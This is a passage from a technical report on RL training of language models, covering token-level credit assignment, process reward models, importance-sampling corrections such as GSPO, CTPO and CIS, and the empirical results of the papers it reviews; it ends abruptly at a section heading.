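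A weight that depends on the sampled token can do more harm. Suppose the policy chooses between two filler words with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and neither affects the reward. Weighting by surprisal, the negative log-probability of the token, gives the common word a weight of 0.105 and the rare one 2.303. The average weighted log-probability gradient for the common word's logit is then

$$0.9\times0.105\times0.1-0.1\times2.303\times0.9\approx-0.198$$

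It would be zero with equal weights. So training pushes the policy towards the rare filler word if the response is already going better than the baseline, and towards the common one if the response is going worse.

Non-negative weights also can't change the sign of the credit. In the three-step chain, a response with a mistake at step 2 received −0.512 at every step. Weighting the first two steps by 0.5 and 1.5 gives −0.256 and −0.768. The correct first step is penalized less, but it is still penalized, even though its exact advantage was +0.128.

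### When extra rewards leave the optimum unchanged

Some methods give rewards for individual tokens instead of weighting a single advantage. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999, is a way to do this safely. It assigns every prefix a number $\Phi$, the potential, and pays each token for the change it causes:

$$r'_t=r_t+\Phi(x,y_{\le t})-\Phi(x,y_{<t})$$

If finished responses have a potential of zero, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the total reward is $R-\Phi(x)$. Since $\Phi(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting it doesn't change the best policy, however badly $\Phi$ predicts success.

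This protection requires every token to receive the sum of all the rewards that come after it, which is $R-\Phi(x,y_{<t})$, the original reward minus a baseline. Shaping therefore removes noise from earlier tokens but not from later ones. To remove both, a method has to credit each token with only its own change in potential, which is unbiased in general only if $\Phi$ is the value function.

For example, suppose $\Phi$ rises by 0.2 whenever the model writes "Therefore". If each token's credit includes all later rewards, the bonus is canceled when $\Phi$ returns to zero at the end. But the model learns to write "Therefore" if each token is credited only with its own change in $\Phi$.

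### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a response. Its training labels can come from people or from sampling. Zhang describes Math-Shepherd, which labels a step correct if enough sampled continuations from that step reach the right answer.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained scorers with three kinds of supervision: step labels from a large process reward model (PRM), whole-solution labels from the same PRM, and checks of the final answer. The training data were between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, sampled from a small model. The test was to pick the best of 500 solutions to each problem. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, and whole-solution labels from the PRM beat answer checking, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. This is good evidence that step labels produce better scorers.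 But the experiment used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, and a policy trained against a scorer can also learn to exploit its mistakes.

How training combines the step scores matters a lot. Suppose a PRM scores each step with the exact probability of eventual success. This probability starts at 0.5, and some steps are padding that leaves it unchanged.

| Response | Step scores | Sum of scores | Lowest score | Sum of changes |
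| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer at once | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Four padding steps, then correct | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Four padding steps, then wrong | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |

If training maximises the sum of the scores, a padded wrong answer beats a direct correct one, although every score is accurate. PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, uses the lowest future score instead of the sum, so good steps can't compensate for a bad one. This ranks the wrong answer last, but it still changes the objective by favouring a direct correct answer over a padded correct one. Only rewarding the changes in score ranks the responses by outcome alone.

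Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding each step with its advantage under a policy $\mu$ leaves the best policy unchanged, even when $\mu$ is poor. The advantages add up to the total reward minus a constant, $\mu$'s expected reward, so this is potential-based shaping with $\mu$'s value function as the potential. Rewarding each step with the expected final reward after it (the Q-function) can instead produce a suboptimal policy. They construct a problem with total rewards between 0 and 1 in which that policy falls at least 1/3 short of the best achievable expected reward.

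Step rewards that preserve the optimal policy don't guarantee faster learning. If $\mu$ never solves a problem from any unfinished prefix, its advantages are zero until the final step, and the step rewards add no information.

### Is learning from outcomes statistically harder?

Jia and colleagues' main theorem compares how much data process supervision and outcome supervision need. They assume a fixed dataset of $H$-step trajectories sampled from one policy. Process data includes a reward for every step, while outcome data includes only the total. Their method fits a step-reward function $\hat r$ so that its sums over trajectories match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing rewards with $\hat r$, so that any algorithm for process data can be used.

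With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated performance of any policy $\pi$ is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state to how often the data policy does. In the worst case, learning from process data also requires a number of examples proportional to this coefficient. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, up to a power of $H$.

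The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel within each recorded trajectory, for instance +1 at one step and −1 at another, but not under a new policy. Shared states prevent this because when many beginnings lead to the same state and many endings follow it, the errors must cancel for nearly every combination of beginning and ending. The total error can therefore hardly vary among the beginnings or among the endings.

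In text, different responses share almost no states. Suppose a response consists of 20 binary choices, the data policy makes them at random, and the new policy always chooses the first option. If the state records only the step number, the coefficient is 2. If it records the whole text, the coefficient at the last step is $2^{20}$, about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They note that when tokens are actions and the text is the state, the coefficient for single steps essentially becomes the one for whole trajectories. The comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but the guarantee for either may require an enormous dataset.

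The power of $H$ also leaves room for a large practical difference. Since the error grows as $H^{3/2}$, the bound on the number of examples grows as $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a gap well inside this range. For a verifier that must learn which of $n$ steps went wrong, it gives the ratio of examples needed without step labels to examples needed with them as $\Theta(n/\ln n)$, meaning that the ratio grows at exactly this rate. That is about 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100, but a growth rate leaves the constant open, so these multiples are illustrations more than predictions. The derivation also divides a lower bound for outcome supervision by an upper bound for process supervision, which shows only that the ratio grows at least this fast.

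Neither result settles the question for a verifier that returns 1 or 0 at the end. Under Jia and colleagues' definition, the process reward for such a task is zero at every step but the last, so process and outcome data are identical. A person who marks step 3 as wrong adds information that is in neither dataset. The theorem also covers only data collected in advance, and Jia and colleagues leave online training to future work.

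### Dividing one reward among tokens

Redistribution starts from the reward for a finished response and gives token $t$ a share $a_t$ of it, with the shares adding up to 1:

$$c_t=a_tR,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t=1$$

A sequence's reward can be divided among its tokens using a reward model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model's final score draws on each token. According to Zhang, RED derives token contributions from a reward model's hidden states, so it needs no further policy samples. SCAR uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a segment's marginal contribution over all orders in which the segments could be added. Exact Shapley values for ten segments require scores for 1,024 subsets, so SCAR estimates them by sampling. For code, an allocator can divide the reward among the lines of a program or patch, so that a faulty comparison gets more of the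 blame than the import statements above it.

A redistribution can bias the gradient even if its shares add up to $R$. If every token receives the sum of all the shares, credit is uniform again. If each token receives only its own share and later ones, the gradient is unbiased only when the earlier shares don't depend on that token, and shares calculated from the finished response usually depend on it.

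Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The second of two tokens is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An allocator assigns it 80% of the reward when it is 1 and 20% when it is 0. The average gradient for the logit of 1 is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.15, so training makes 1 more likely only because the allocator assigns it a larger share of the reward.

Splitting the advantage among tokens also reintroduces a division by length. In a 1,000-token response, each token gets the full advantage under uniform credit but only a thousandth of it under equal shares. Long wrong answers are then penalized too little per token, as with GRPO's per-response averaging.

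KTAE adjusts a token's advantage according to how strongly that token is statistically associated with correct answers. In Li and colleagues' tests of Outcome-grounded Advantage Reshaping (OAR) on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, KTAE averaged 59.0 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for GRPO. They took some of KTAE's scores from its original report, so its training conditions may not match exactly. Association is also a risky guide to credit, because a phrase that appears mostly in completed solutions will be associated with correct answers even if it contributes nothing to them.

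### Weights from token entropy

The entropy $H_t$ of the next-token distribution measures how uncertain the policy is before it chooses a token. One common rule, which Li and colleagues attribute to Cheng and colleagues (2025), adds a bonus for uncertain positions:

$$\tilde A_t=A+\min\big(\alpha H_t,\ |A|/\kappa\big)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ scales the bonus, and $\kappa$ limits it to a fraction of the advantage. The software treats the entropy as a constant when it computes the gradient.

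$H_t$ depends only on the text before token $t$, so adding the bonus $\alpha H_t$ to the advantage is the same as subtracting a baseline. On fresh samples, this doesn't change the average gradient, apart from effects of dividing by response length. Otherwise, only the cap on the bonus can change the average gradient, because the cap depends on $|A|$, which depends on the reward.

At a success rate of 25%, GRPO's advantages are 1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for wrong ones. If $\kappa$ is 2 and the cap applies to both, the bonuses are 0.87 and 0.29. Adding them raises the difference between the two advantages from 2.31 to 2.89, which enlarges the average gradient by 25%. At a success rate of 75%, the bonuses shrink the average gradient by 25%, and at 50% they leave it unchanged. So at uncertain positions the rule gives more weight to hard prompts and less to easy ones.

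Other methods update only the most uncertain (highest-entropy) tokens. Lafuente-Mercado cites work in which training on a minority of high-entropy tokens matched or beat training on all tokens in some settings. This fits the earlier finding that nearly certain tokens add little noise and receive little credit, although a token can be uncertain without affecting the reward.

### Perturbing tokens to see whether the answer changes

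OAR is designed to measure each token's influence on the answer directly. Its more accurate version, OAR-P, replaces one token of the response with a padding token and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The token's score is the KL divergence between the model's probability distributions over the final answer with and without the replacement. This takes one forward pass per token, up to 1,024 per response in Li and colleagues' experiments.

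A cheaper version, OAR-G, adds a little random noise to all the token embeddings and uses one backward pass to estimate how sensitive the answer distribution is to each of them. (The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum, with zero gradient, when nothing has changed.)

Both versions rescale the scores to between 0 and 1. Tokens below a threshold get weights between 0 and 1, and those above it get weights of up to 3. A final rescaling makes the weights in each response average 1, which avoids the division by length.

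Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the DAPO mathematics problems with groups of eight responses. Each score is the average of one-attempt and 32-attempt results on three competition sets and one-attempt results on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

| Token weights | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 |
| Random | 51.1 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 |
| OAR-G | 53.2 |
| OAR-P | 53.7 |

The random control draws weights independently of the text, which doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. Weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 raise the noise from idle tokens by about a third relative to the signal, but the score hardly changed in the control. OAR's gain therefore doesn't come from unequal weights as such. However, the results don't include the spread across training runs, and OAR-P uses far more computation per response than GRPO.

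To test whether the scores identify important tokens, Li and colleagues took 500 responses and replaced tokens one at a time with the policy's second most likely token. The policy then completed each response greedily. If the final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, they counted the original token as decisive. Both versions of OAR identified more of the decisive tokens than entropy did.

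Unlike this check, the padding test keeps the later text. If the model writes "13" in step 2 and copies it into step 3, masking the first "13" may leave the answer unchanged, even though that token caused the mistake. The test also measures influence on the answer, not on its correctness. In a wrong response, a correct step and a mistaken one can both influence the answer, and OAR then increases the blame on both.

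### When token signals degenerate

Lafuente-Mercado argues that several common signals fail with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, called an adapter. Because the adapter changes the model only slightly, surprisal and entropy mostly reflect the original model, and the change in log-probability since the start of training is tiny for every token. After normalisation, the resulting weights can be almost equal or concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens.

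His alternative, ARCA, weights a token by how far the adapter moves the last layer's hidden state at that position:

$$\alpha_t=\lVert h_t^{\text{adapted}}-h_t^{\text{base}}\rVert,\qquad w_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\varepsilon}{\sum_k(\alpha_k+\varepsilon)}$$

This takes one extra forward pass with the adapter switched off. The small constant $\varepsilon$ makes the weights equal if the adapter has no measurable effect.

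He trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH for 100 steps with four responses per prompt and tested each method on 200 problems. The effective share of tokens in the table is $1/(T\sum_t w_t^2)$, which is 100% when all tokens have equal weight and close to zero when a few tokens get nearly all the weight.

| Signal | Effective share of tokens | Greedy accuracy | Solved within four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
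| Uniform | 100% | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Surprisal | 5.2% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in entropy | 7.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Change in log-probability | 5.5% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| ARCA | 33.4% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The three output-based signals concentrated on very few tokens, but the experiment doesn't show that LoRA was the cause, because it had no comparison with full fine-tuning. Surprisal is concentrated in any confident model, with or without an adapter. If 95 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other five have 0.3, the effective share is 6.7%.

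ARCA's weights were less extreme, but they did not improve greedy accuracy over uniform credit. With one training run per method and a sampling error of about 3.5 points per score, only surprisal's ten-point deficit stands out from the noise. A large adapter residual shows where earlier training changed the model, which may not be where the current response went right or wrong. Because each response's weights sum to 1, every method in the table, including the uniform one, gives long responses less weight per token.

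### The model scores its own tokens after feedback

In self-distillation, the model reads its own response again, this time with feedback $f$ in the prompt, such as a failed test or a correct solution. A token gets credit if the feedback makes it more likely:

$$c_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

One extra forward pass scores every token. This credit can be positive for one step and negative for another in the same response, which is not possible with a non-negative weight.

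An ideal case shows what the rule measures. Suppose the feedback were simply the fact that the response will succeed, and the model updated its probabilities perfectly. By Bayes' rule, a token's probability would then change in proportion to the chance of success after it, so that

$$c_t=\log V(x,y_{\le t})-\log V(x,y_{<t})$$

IGPO, a method for agents in Zhang's survey, assigns the same credit to each turn and calls it information gain. It uses a verifier or a language model to estimate the probabilities. In the three-step chain, each correct step multiplies the chance of success by 1.25 and gets a credit of 0.22, including the correct first step of a failed response. A mistake reduces the chance to zero and gets a credit of minus infinity, so a practical method has to limit the credit.

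When each token is weighted by its own $c_t$, the average gradient moves the policy towards the feedback-conditioned model at each prefix. In the ideal case, that model generates only successful responses, so imitating it is consistent with maximising the reward. But before the policy gets there, the gradient differs from the REINFORCE gradient because it depends on ratios, so raising a prefix's chance of success from 1% to 2% gets as much credit as raising it from 50% to 100%.

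A real model updates imperfectly when given the correct solution. It may favour a particular wording, or text that assumes the answer is already known, and tokens then receive credit for these differences too. SC-GRPO reduces this problem by using the model's self-conditioned predictions only to weight tokens, and only from trajectories that a verifier has checked. CAPO has the model write a critique of each step and turns the critique into a score, but Zhang points out that the model may overrate its own work.

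### Credit for turns in long tasks

An agent that uses tools alternates between writing a message and receiving a result, so the turn is the natural unit of credit. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. In a task that long, one wrong command at turn 3 can lead a sequence-level reward to penalize dozens of sensible later turns as well.

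GiGPO compares turns that start from the same situation. Suppose three of eight attempts at a household task succeed, and all three are among the four that reached the kitchen with the key. A success has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 when compared with all eight attempts, but only 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 when compared with the four that reached the same state, because most attempts from there succeed. The one failure from that state gets −0.75 instead of −0.375.

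The comparison is a baseline that depends on the state. If it leaves out the attempt being scored, treating slightly different situations as the same makes the gradient noisier but not biased. GiGPO beat GRPO on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

Other methods score turns with an additional model. TARL uses a language model as a judge and reports a gain of more than 6% in the pass rate on τ-bench, a test of tool use. It also mixed mathematics problems into the training, so the gain may not come from credit assignment alone. AgentPRM trains a critic on successive turns and reports eight times the sample efficiency of labelling steps by sampled continuations. CARL updates only the turns at which the policy is most uncertain. It matched training on all turns with 72% fewer gradient updates, which saves training computation but doesn't reduce the number of attempts the agent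 makes.

Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one, but elsewhere rejects any universal multiplier based on length. Zhang is right to reject a universal multiplier, for the same reasons that apply to response length.

### When the sign of credit is undetermined

All these signals raise the question of what credit means. Zhang defines it as a contrast between the action taken, $a$, and a reference action $a'$ drawn from a stated distribution $q$:

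$$\Delta=\mathbb E[R\text{ after }a]-\mathbb E_{a'\sim q}[R\text{ after }a']$$

Both branches start from the same state and continue under the same policy. If $q$ is the policy itself, $\Delta$ is the advantage used throughout this report. The credit depends on the reference. In the toy example, the credit for writing "12" is +0.5 relative to the policy and +1 relative to "13".

He then shows that records of text, action and outcome may not determine even the sign. In his example, a hidden variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the visible text is always the same, the action equals the hidden variable, and the reward is always 1. For instance, an agent might retry a payment (action 1) or continue (action 0) depending on a status flag missing from the log. The table shows two worlds that would produce identical logs.

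| Hidden flag | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: payment failed | Retry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0: payment succeeded | Continue | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, continuing after a failed payment loses the order and an unnecessary retry is harmless, so retrying is better by 1/2 on average. In world B, the shop accepts late payment but an unnecessary retry charges the customer twice, so retrying is worse by 1/2 on average. No method can distinguish the two worlds using the log, however much data the log contains.

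The example works only if the action carries information missing from the log. A policy that samples its action from the recorded text alone chooses independently of the flag. In world A it would then succeed every time it retried and half the time it continued, and in world B the reverse. If the record includes everything the policy saw, fresh samples from the current policy are therefore enough to estimate the average credit, and the policy gradient remains correct. The problem is serious for logs from other agents and for systems whose memory or tool state goes unrecorded. Even with fresh samples, we can't tell from the data whether one particular retry helped.

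Zhang gives two sets of conditions for identifying credit. In an experiment, the software must restore the same effective state before each branch, both actions must be possible and keep their meaning, and the branches must share the continuation policy, time limit, reward and source of randomness. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. With logs alone, the recorded state must include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and both actions must have a chance of occurring in that state.

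Scores from process reward models, language-model judges and probability ratios meet neither set of conditions by themselves. They may help training, but Zhang classifies them as predictions or proxies until someone checks them against real alternative continuations.

### How fairly papers test finer credit

Zhang also audited how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments. He chose them from a collection of 69, and they are not a random sample.

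| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison with credit for whole responses or episodes | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit method | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| The extra cost of the credit method, in numbers | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated its training runs, compared with nine of the 27 on agents and multi-agent systems. Half of these 42 papers gave no measure of uncertainty.

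Zhang found no paper that systematically compares many responses with uniform credit against fewer responses with finer credit at a fixed compute budget. This gap matters most for methods that use computation for judges, perturbations or extra continuations, because GRPO could use the same computation to sample more responses. Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes worth the extra computation as tasks get longer.

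## What changes when responses come from a different version of the model?

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the model being trained, but the responses used to estimate it usually come from a slightly different version. Importance ratios can correct for the difference, but the exact correction becomes too noisy for long responses. Practical methods therefore use approximations that introduce some bias and can make the average update depend on the baseline.

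### Why the samples are rarely fresh

Sampling is slow, so many systems take several gradient steps on each batch. Only the first step uses responses from the current model, and the rest are off-policy. *Rethinking GSPO* (Liu, 2025) describes a training run in which 855 of the 1,140 gradient steps were off-policy, the proportion that four steps per batch would give.

Many systems also sample and train at the same time to keep their processors busy. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that even a single response can then contain text from several versions of the model. Agent tasks make this worse because they can take anywhere from minutes to days.

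A third cause remains even when the sampler and the trainer have the same parameters. Separate programs usually generate the text and compute the gradients, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, partly because of the order-dependent rounding described earlier. For example, in one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. This training–inference mismatch grows if the sampler uses lower-precision numbers to save time (quantisation). It is also larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token.

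### The exact correction and its cost

Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the responses. For any function $h$ of the response,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[h(y)]=\sum_y\mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,h(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu}[w(y)\,h(y)]$$

This holds if $\mu$ can produce every response that $\pi_\theta$ can. The weight $w$ is the sequence-level importance ratio. Since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, $w$ is a product of token ratios:

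$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Multiplying each response's gradient by $w$ gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. The trouble is that small differences multiply. Suppose the token log-ratios are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their sum then has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt T$, which for $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 tokens is 1. If $w$ is roughly lognormal, the effective share of the samples is

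$$\frac{(\mathbb E\,w)^2}{\mathbb E\,w^2}=e^{-T\sigma^2}$$

| Standard deviation per token | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.03 | 41% | 0.01% | about 0% |

If the log-probability ratio between the two versions of the model has a standard deviation of 0.03 per token, a 10,000-token response typically has an importance weight of about 0.01, and a few responses with much larger weights dominate the batch. A batch of 1,000 such responses would carry less information than one response sampled from the current model.

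### Correcting one token at a time

PPO and GRPO weight each token's log-probability gradient by its own ratio $\rho_t$. These ratios stay close to 1 however long the response is, but Han and Hu show that they give the gradient of a surrogate objective rather than of the expected reward. The surrogate corrects the choice of one token while the text before and after it still comes from the sampler.

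In a small example, a response has two binary tokens, each with its own logit, and earns a reward of 1 only if both are 1. The sampler chose 1 with probability 0.5 at each position, and the current model does so with probability 0.6. The true gradient for each logit is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. With token ratios, the average update is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.120, because each token's ratio leaves the other token at the sampler's probability of 0.5.

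The surrogate is accurate when the two policies are close, but it compares the updated model with the sampler, not with the current model. Han and Hu warn that if a quantised sampler performs worse than the model in training, an update can improve on the sampler and still make the model worse.

PPO also limits how far the ratio can move:

$$\min\big(\rho_tA,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

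When $A$ is positive and $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, the second term is smaller and constant, so the token's gradient is zero. The same happens when $A$ is negative and $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. Clipping thus removes the push on a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. A token with a ratio of 100 and a negative advantage still keeps its full weight, so clipping doesn't limit every weight.

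With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3 and drops out of the update, whereas a token that starts at 0.90 can never exceed 1.11. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, describes tokens that dropped out after the first step on a batch and contributed nothing to the later ones. Its method, CISPO, limits the weight and keeps the gradient:

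$$\operatorname{sg}\big[\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big]\;A\;\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The operator $\operatorname{sg}$ means the weight is treated as a constant. If the rare token's ratio reached 3 and the cap were 2, CISPO would still promote the token with weight 2, while PPO would ignore it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) sets the lower limit to zero, so only the upper cap remains. The rule is then the same as truncated importance sampling (TIS), which uses $\min(\rho_t,C)$. Masked importance sampling (MIS) instead drops any token whose ratio lies outside a chosen interval.

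*MiniMax-M1* reports that CISPO's cap introduces a slight bias, but that the method reduced variance and stabilised training. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent methods.

### GSPO averages the ratio over the response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives every token in a response the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

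$$s(y)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

The method applies PPO's clipping to $s$, the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it keeps or drops the whole response. If the token log-ratios are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of $\log s$ for a response of $T$ tokens is $\sigma^2/T$. For $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation of $\log s$ is 0.0001, whereas for the log of the full product of token ratios it is 1. In Liu's run, where responses averaged 817 tokens, the measured variance differed from this prediction by a factor of 3.1. Liu attributes the difference to correlated tokens and uneven lengths.

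GSPO's weights have low variance because they use the average log-ratio per token instead of the exact sequence ratio. *ReSPO* (2026) notes that two responses with the same average therefore get the same weight, whatever their lengths. At an average of 0.001, a 100-token response and a 10,000-token response both get a weight of 1.001, but their exact ratios are about 1.1 and 22,000. GSPO also averages the token gradients over the response, so it has the same bias towards long wrong answers as GRPO.

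Liu shows that $s$ equals the old model's perplexity on the response divided by the new model's. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. Liu's conclusion that GSPO therefore optimises perplexity doesn't follow, because the advantage decides whether a response becomes more or less likely, and the weight hardly varies. With the clipping limits in Liu's run, between 0.0003 and 0.0004, a response whose ratio lies inside the limits has a weight between 0.9996 and 1.0004.

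GSPO's weight may therefore have almost no effect on training, with most of the method's effect coming from its clipping. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, by removing the weight and keeping the clipping. The training reward curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped. This is preliminary evidence from one model, but it is consistent with the size of the numbers above.

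### Correcting the text so far

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, multiply the ratios only up to the current token:

$$\rho_t^{\text{cum}}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k$$

Multiplying the ratios only up to token $t$ corrects for the probability of reaching that token and choosing it. The later ratios average 1 for any text so far, so leaving them out removes noise. When the policies are close, the weight on token 1,000 of a 10,000-token response has about a tenth of the full product's variance, though the weight on the last token still has all of it.

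The estimate is provably unbiased if each token has its own advantage under the current policy. The experiments instead use GRPO's single advantage for the whole response, which the proof does not cover. With a single advantage, each token is weighted by a final reward that depends on text the old model wrote after that token, and the cumulative ratio doesn't correct for that text. The two-token example shows the effect. Its last column subtracts a baseline of 0.25, the sampler's expected reward.

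| Weight | Average update, token 1 | Average update, token 2 | Both, with baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| Token ratio | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.120 and 0.120 |
| Geometric mean | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.132 and 0.132 |
| Cumulative ratio | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.120 and 0.144 |
| Sequence ratio (exact) | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 and 0.144 |

The cumulative ratio is exact for the last token, but no better than the token ratio for the first. (The values omit clipping and GSPO's division by length.)

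Zhang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of $\log\rho_t^{\text{cum}}$ during training and found that it grew as $\sqrt t$, as independent log-ratios would predict. Fixed limits of 0.5 and 5 on the ratio therefore clipped almost no early tokens but up to 20% of late ones. Their method, CTPO, widens its limits on the log-ratio in proportion to $\sqrt t$, which kept the share of clipped tokens between 5% and 10% throughout. The limits become very wide, reaching about 0.14 and 55 on the ratio itself at token 6,400.

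They trained two models to solve mathematics problems with Python code, and averaged the scores over four competition sets.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO with fixed limits | – | 55.7 |
| CTPO | 51.4 | 58.8 |

With fixed limits, the cumulative ratio beats GSPO by only 0.2 points, so the wider limits account for nearly all of the gain on the larger model. Most of that gain comes from one test set, AIME 2025, and the results don't include the spread across training runs.

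A response can also be divided into segments, each with its own geometric mean. *HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) places the boundaries where the model's uncertainty peaks. On AIME 2025, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 8.3%, compared with 5.8% for GSPO and 4.6% for GRPO. The lead over GSPO is less than one question out of 30. The method also gives uncertain segments more weight, so the gain may not come from the ratios.

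### Truncating rounding errors can do harm

For numerical mismatch, the token ratio depends on the model's confidence as well as on the size of the error. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express this as

$$\rho_t-1=(1-p_t)\,(e^{\epsilon_t}-1)$$

where $p_t$ is the training software's probability for the token, and $\epsilon_t$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A difference of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.32 for a token with probability 0.5, but only 1.006 for one with probability 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that the spread of $\epsilon_t$ hardly depends on confidence. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore acts mostly on uncertain tokens. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), caps the ratio at $1+\lambda(1-p_t)$ instead. With $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 3.07 at a probability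 of 0.1 and 1.23 at 0.9.

Three mixture-of-experts models were trained on GSM8K, and accuracy was averaged over five mathematics benchmarks and three runs. The IcePop method in the table is a form of masking.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Capped token ratio (TIS) | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
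| Masked token ratio (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Capped sequence ratio | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS has the highest average for every model, but it leads the next best method by only 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is similar to the spread between runs. The order of the other methods changes with the model; GSPO, for example, is last on the smallest model and second on the largest. Answers to GSM8K questions are short, so these results are a weak test of the sequence ratio's main problem.

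A cap that is too tight can do more harm than no correction. A cap of 1, which truncates every ratio above 1, reduced the smallest model's average to 8.8, compared with 31.0 without any correction. A cap of 1.13 gave 8.9, with a very large spread between runs. CIS fell to 29.0 when its cap for near-certain tokens became tighter than the precision of the stored probabilities, possibly because rounding errors go both ways and partly cancel, while a tight cap cuts only one side and leaves a systematic bias. A safe cap is well outside the range of normal noise.

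Caps don't guarantee stability either. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncation and masking sometimes only delay collapse, which is consistent with the mixed results these methods had in the Optimal Token Baseline's tests. *Beyond Precision* treats mismatch as an optimisation problem and proposes changing the learning rate over time.

### When a baseline changes the average update

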